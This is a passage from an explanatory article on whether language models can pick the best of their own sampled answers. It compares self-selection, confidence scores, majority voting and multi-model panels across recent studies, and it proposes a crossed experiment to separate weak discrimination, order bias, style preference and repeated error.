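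For the four models that Jiang and colleagues describe as among the strongest, 14 of 15 gains were positive. Fifteen fair coin tosses would give at least 14 heads about once in 2,000 tries, though the tests share questions and so aren't fully independent. The study is good evidence that these older models gained little from choosing among their own answers, but it doesn't show that they gained nothing.

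### Newer models gain a little

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, had Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B each select from their own answers on eight benchmarks. Each model chose among five programs for each coding problem and three answers for each reasoning problem. It checked every candidate against a list of criteria, then compared the top two in both orders. Selection did better than taking the first answer in 11 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in three and the same in two. The average gain was 1.3 percentage points.

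The largest gain for Gemma was on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, from 83.2% to 87.6%, but the verifier was also given information on whether each program compiled and passed the public tests, so the gain doesn't reflect self-judgment alone. On the five reasoning benchmarks, the average gain was 0.9 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen. Some of these benchmarks are very small, and Qwen's 5-point gain on the AMC mathematics competition comes from two of 40 problems. Others left almost no room for improvement, such as MATH-500, where 98.6% of Gemma's first answers were correct.

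Reading a model's confidence directly can work better than these figures suggest. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares ways of picking one of five answers on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Picking the answer that the model gave the highest probability of being true raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.8 points over a random pick in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

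A majority vote is harder to beat than a randomly picked answer. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compares both with universal self-consistency, in which the model reads its answers and picks the most consistent one. With ten samples per question, Qwen3-8B averaged 74.0% for a single answer, 75.4% for its own choice and 77.1% for a majority vote across six short-answer benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 64.3%, 67.7% and 72.2%. Llama 3.3 70B came much closer to the vote, with 81.4%, 82.5% and 82.7%. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, however, the 70B model scored 79.9% with its own choice and 82.3% with a single answer.

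A larger model did no better against the vote. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B score 12 of its own answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. The table shows four of the seven benchmarks. The last column gives the accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one.

| Benchmark | Highest own score | Majority vote | Perfect selector |
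|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The table supports the conclusion that scoring was worse than voting, which is narrower than Liu's conclusion that a model can't judge its own outputs. It doesn't include a random pick for comparison, and in Oh and Lee's results a choice that lost to the vote usually still beat a single answer. The GPQA figures are also surprisingly low. Guessing on its four-option questions would give 25%, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B got 52.5% with its first answers in Tomihari and Ichikawa's study. The prompts or the grading may have lowered the larger model's scores.

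These results update the 2024 finding but don't overturn it. Newer models usually choose better than chance from their own samples, but the gain is often only a point or two. When answers can be matched, a simple vote often works better.

### Agreement across prompts and within one

A model can look like a good judge and still choose badly. Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one:

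| Question | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 and 0.8 | 85 and 90 |
| Hard | 0.3 and 0.2 | 20 and 25 |

Across the four answers, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.97 because the judge gives higher scores on the question that produces better answers. But for each question, it scores the worse answer higher. A selector only compares answers to the same question, so most of what produces the high correlation does not help it choose.

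GPT-5 showed a milder form of this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where its scores for four answers per prompt correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. To express what this costs, Landesberg uses

recovery = (quality of chosen answer − quality of random answer) / (quality of best answer − quality of random answer),

with each quality averaged over the prompts. A random selector has a recovery of 0% and a perfect one 100%. GPT-5 had 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

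Adding obviously bad answers to the test raised the same judge's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four serious candidates. A developer who tests a selector on a mixture of good and obviously bad answers will therefore overestimate how well it chooses among samples of similar quality.

The gap between the two correlations appeared for all five judges that Landesberg tested on a smaller set of up to 500 prompts:

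| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the four answers to each prompt, so it came closest of the five judges to selecting from its own samples. It was also the worst judge. The test can't show whether self-preference was the cause, because Llama may simply be the least capable of the five, and there were no pools of answers from other sources on which to check.

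In a small pilot, Landesberg had Llama 3.3 70B write four answers to each of 24 prompts and GPT-4.1-mini choose among them. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. Although the recovery figure is very imprecise with only 24 prompts, it illustrates that selection from one model's samples can fail even when the selector has no text of its own to favour.

### Four causes of a poor choice

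Poor selection has at least four possible causes, and each predicts a different pattern in which answers the selector picks.

| Cause | What the selector tends to pick | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak discrimination | Right and wrong answers at almost the rate of a random draw | Wrong answers that are easier to spot, or a more capable selector |
| Order bias | Whichever answer is in a favoured position | Shuffling the answers |
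| Taste for habitual style | The more familiar of two equally correct answers | Rewriting the answers in one style |
| Repeated error | The wrong result that the selector usually reaches itself | A selector that makes different mistakes |

Weak discrimination means that the selector can't tell good answers from bad ones, so its choices should improve when the wrong answers are more obvious. Jiang and colleagues made them more obvious by replacing the wrong answers in the trivia pools with the model's correct answers to other questions, and by multiplying or dividing the wrong results in the mathematics pools by 100. Selection improved on both tasks, by a large margin on trivia. The models could therefore do what the prompt asked, but not well when the wrong answers were plausible. This doesn't rule out repeated error, because the changes also removed the model's own mistakes.

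If the answers are in random order, order bias can't lower average accuracy below that of a random draw, because even a selector that always picks the first answer is picking a random one. The bias can still be detected in pools of four shuffled answers, where an unbiased selector would pick each position about 25% of the time and would choose the same answer after another shuffle. Jiang and colleagues reordered the candidates and found very similar accuracy, but as with universal self-consistency, this doesn't show that the choices stayed the same.

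A selector's preference for its habitual style is easiest to detect when the candidate answers are equally correct. If a pool contains two correct answers that use the same method, and the selector keeps picking the more familiar one after their order is shuffled, quality doesn't explain the preference. This preference could raise or lower accuracy, depending on the covariance between quality and familiarity discussed earlier.

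When a model repeats the same error, a selector can leave average accuracy unchanged even though its individual choices are very predictable. Suppose a model is right in 75% of its samples on half the questions and in 25% on the other half. On the harder half, its wrong samples all give the same result. A random draw is right 50% of the time. A selector that always picks the most common result is right on every question in the easier half and on none in the harder half, so it is also right 50% of the time. The selector appears to have no skill or bias on average, but splitting the questions by how often the model solves them would show that selection helps on the easier half and hurts on the harder one.

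*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) shows how far such errors can limit a reasoning model. It estimates that majority voting with unlimited samples would give GPT-OSS-20B an accuracy of 90.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On the other three problems, the model's most common answer was wrong, so drawing more samples would make the vote more likely to select a wrong answer.

The causes can also reinforce each other. A model that can't check a proof must rely mostly on the proof's position, wording or conclusion. Training the model to tell good samples from bad ones could therefore also reduce its order bias and its preference for familiar wording, even though the training targeted neither.

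### The missing direct tests

Three tests would separate a model's preference for its usual style from the other causes. The first would measure how the model's choices relate to the log-probability it assigns each answer, while holding correctness fixed. The second would have the model that wrote the answers and several other models rank the same set. The third would rewrite all the answers in one style and check whether the original model's choices changed. None of the studies described here reports any of these tests in a form that isolates self-preference within one model's samples.

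The closest results on familiarity come from studies that select answers by the model's token probabilities. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) sampled 64 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. Low perplexity didn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, and it disproportionately favoured responses with no final answer. A selector based only on familiarity would therefore make some obviously bad choices on this task.

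*Justified or Just Convincing?* reports a more favourable result on one of its two benchmarks. Picking the most probable of five answers raised accuracy over a random pick by 5.1, 2.5 and 2.1 points for three models. Picking the answer the model rated most likely to be true raised it by 3.0, 2.1 and 6.2 points. For the first two models, then, choosing by probability worked at least as well as choosing by the model's own rating. Above-chance accuracy therefore can't show that a selector is judging correctness, because it could do as well by choosing familiar, high-probability text. On the other benchmark, the gain from picking the most probable answer was zero to three decimal places for all three models, which suggests a failed or missing calculation rather than a finding.

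These studies measure whether familiarity predicts correctness, but not whether a model that reads its answers and picks one tends to pick familiar ones.

Apart from Landesberg's results, *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) comes closest to comparing several selectors on the same pools of samples. On 512 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, baseline accuracy was 18.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, 23.8% with Qwen3-32B, and 32.6% when selection used an 8-billion-parameter model's probabilities for the options. The pools contained a right answer equally often in each case, so the differences come entirely from selection. But the selectors differ in both size and scoring method, and the paper doesn't compare the model that generated each pool with other models as selectors. So far, rewriting outputs has reduced measured self-preference only in comparisons between models.

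### A crossed experiment

An experiment to decide between the causes would need several models to each sample a pool of answers to the same questions, then choose from every pool, including their own. A program would check the final answers. Five models, 400 questions and four random orders of each pool would require 5 × 5 × 400 × 4 = 40,000 choices. The most useful questions would be those a model solves in roughly 20% to 80% of its attempts, because a choice can affect accuracy only when the pool contains both right and wrong answers.

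The first result would be a table of recoveries, with a row for each selector and a column for each author. Suppose two of the models had these invented values:

| Selector | Pool by model A | Pool by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% |

Model A does worse on its own pool, but that alone could mean that its pool is harder. Model B's results help check this. Each model averages 50% over the two pools, so neither is the better selector overall. The models average 42.5% when selecting from their own answers and 57.5% when selecting from each other's, a gap of 15 points. Differences in selecting ability and pool difficulty cancel out in this comparison.

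In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design in which eleven open-weight vision-language models graded their own and one another's answers to questions about images against a reference answer. After the researchers accounted for answer quality and judge leniency, every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. The study compared models and had them grade one answer at a time, so it doesn't show how a model chooses among its own samples. Its 1.74 million judgments do show that a crossed study is feasible on a large scale.

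A loss on the model's own pools still wouldn't reveal its cause. For that, the researchers would have to model the individual choices. If the selector picks one answer from a pool, they could fit

P(answer i is chosen) = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j),

v_i = α × correct_i + w × familiarity_i + m × match_i + l × length_i + position effect.

Here the researchers would compute the selector's familiarity with each answer without the other candidates in view. Match is 1 if the answer contains the selector's most common wrong result when it solves the question itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers would find that result using samples outside the pool. A fixed bonus for the selector's own text cancels, as before, so it doesn't need a term.

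A low α in every pool would indicate weak discrimination, and large position effects would indicate order bias. A positive w would mean that the selector favours familiar text beyond what correctness and length explain, and a positive m would point to repeated error. The researchers would fit these weights separately for each selector, once on its own pools and once on those of other models. If w is the same in both, the selector has a general preference for familiar text that also affects how it judges its own samples. If w is higher in its own pools, something about its own writing strengthens that preference.

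It could be hard to tell whether a model prefers an answer for its familiar wording or because it is repeating an error, since a result that the model often reaches may also come with wording that it often uses. Comparing two correct answers with the same final result avoids this problem, because neither correctness nor the result can then explain the choice. If the model picked the more familiar answer 55% of the time instead of 50%, researchers would need about 780 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard two-sided test. At 60%, they would need about 200. Several pairs from one question provide less information than the same number from different questions.

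Even then, the selector might prefer the more familiar answer because it is clearer. A second part of the experiment would therefore change only the wording. A model outside the group would write each solution in two versions, one close to the selector's usual style and one close to another model's. A person or a program would check that both versions contain the same steps and result, and the selector would choose between them in both orders. A consistent preference would then have to come from the presentation. Repeating this with a selector that has different habits would show whether models agree that the preferred version is better written or whether it is only more familiar to one of them.

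The full version of the design requires open-weight models, because many commercial interfaces don't provide log-probabilities for text the user supplies. Automatic checking also restricts it to tasks with verifiable answers, although stylistic preferences could matter more in summaries or advice.

### What another selector could fix

The usual response to suspected self-preference is to have a different model choose. Whether this helps depends on the cause, and an improvement wouldn't prove that the original selector was biased. GPT-5.2's recovery was 69.4% on pools where Llama 3.3 70B's was 18.6%, but a more capable judge should do better whoever wrote the answers. Replacing the author as selector would help beyond the difference in ability only if models in the crossed table chose less well from their own pools than their overall ability would predict.

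If the problem is weak discrimination, a stronger selector is the most direct solution. Changing the procedure helps less reliably. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer instead of using one reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Comparing every pair of answers in pools of four lowered GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% and used more than twice as many tokens. In his test on single pairs, however, direct comparison helped GPT-5. A developer therefore has to test a format on pools of the size the system will use.

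Order bias needs no new selector. Shuffling the answers and averaging over several orders removes most of it, at the cost of more calls.

If a model prefers samples in its own usual style, using a model with a different style as the selector could help. However, the selector would have its own preferences, and the two models will share some of them if they were trained on similar data. A panel of models averages out only the preferences that its members don't share. The crossed experiment would show whether shared or unshared preferences are more common. If every model favours the same answers in a pool after controlling for correctness, adding more judges won't remove the bias.

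When a model repeats the same error across its samples, the selector should be a panel of models that make different mistakes, and having them solve the problem can work better than having them grade the candidates. In Liu's study, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved every question once without seeing the 12 candidates, and the selector used the answer that most of them gave. Accuracy was 56.7% on AIME 2024, the maximum possible with that pool of candidates, and 72.6% on OlympiadBench. On GPQA it was 35.9%, 2.6 points above the candidates' majority vote, but that gain wasn't significant.

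Some of this gain probably comes from adding better solvers. On AIME 2024, the panel's majority was right 70.0% of the time on its own, while the majority of Qwen's 12 samples was right only 36.7% of the time. To address this, Liu compares panels of equal accuracy and reports that independent errors still helped. Four different models also did better than a vote over 32 samples from one model. Since the panel doesn't read the candidates, its success doesn't show whether Qwen preferred its own style.

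Voting can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Liu calculates how often this should happen from the members' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a model that is wrong gives the same popular wrong answer. For M models,

P(all agree on one wrong answer) = s^M × Π_{j=0}^{M−1} [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

For example, four models that are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, are all wrong on 11.6% of questions. They all give the same wrong answer on 0.7% of questions if s is 0.5, and on 7.6% if s is 0.9. Unanimous agreement is the strongest possible signal, but on those questions it supports a wrong answer.

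The measured rates were zero on both AIME sets, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to multiple choice, which forces wrong answers to coincide. That can't be the whole explanation, because wrong answers should coincide more often on GPQA, which has only four options, than on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Mistakes in the answer key, or in reading the models' chosen letters, would also make a panel look unanimously wrong.

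Adding a weaker model to an ensemble can still improve accuracy. Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B with Nemotron Nano 9B, whose own limit on AIME 2025 was 73.0%. Together they reached 93.3%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B alone. The gain is one problem out of 30, but it shows that a model with a lower average can be right where a better one repeats an error.

Another remedy is to pool answers from several models, but this makes the choice harder. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2025), systems that draw on several models often do worse than a majority vote over one model's samples. Their answers are more varied and so more likely to include a right one, but the system still has to identify it. If one of the models that wrote the answers also makes the choice, the fixed bonus it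 gives its own text affects the result again.

Selection cannot help when every candidate is wrong, so Tomihari and Ichikawa had the model use its criticisms to write up to three new candidates before choosing again. This did better than selection alone in nine of 16 combinations, and it solved some coding problems that every original candidate had failed. The largest improvement was on GPQA, where Qwen3-32B rose from 53.0% to 57.1%. The same model wrote, criticised and chose the new answers, so an error it makes consistently could survive every stage.
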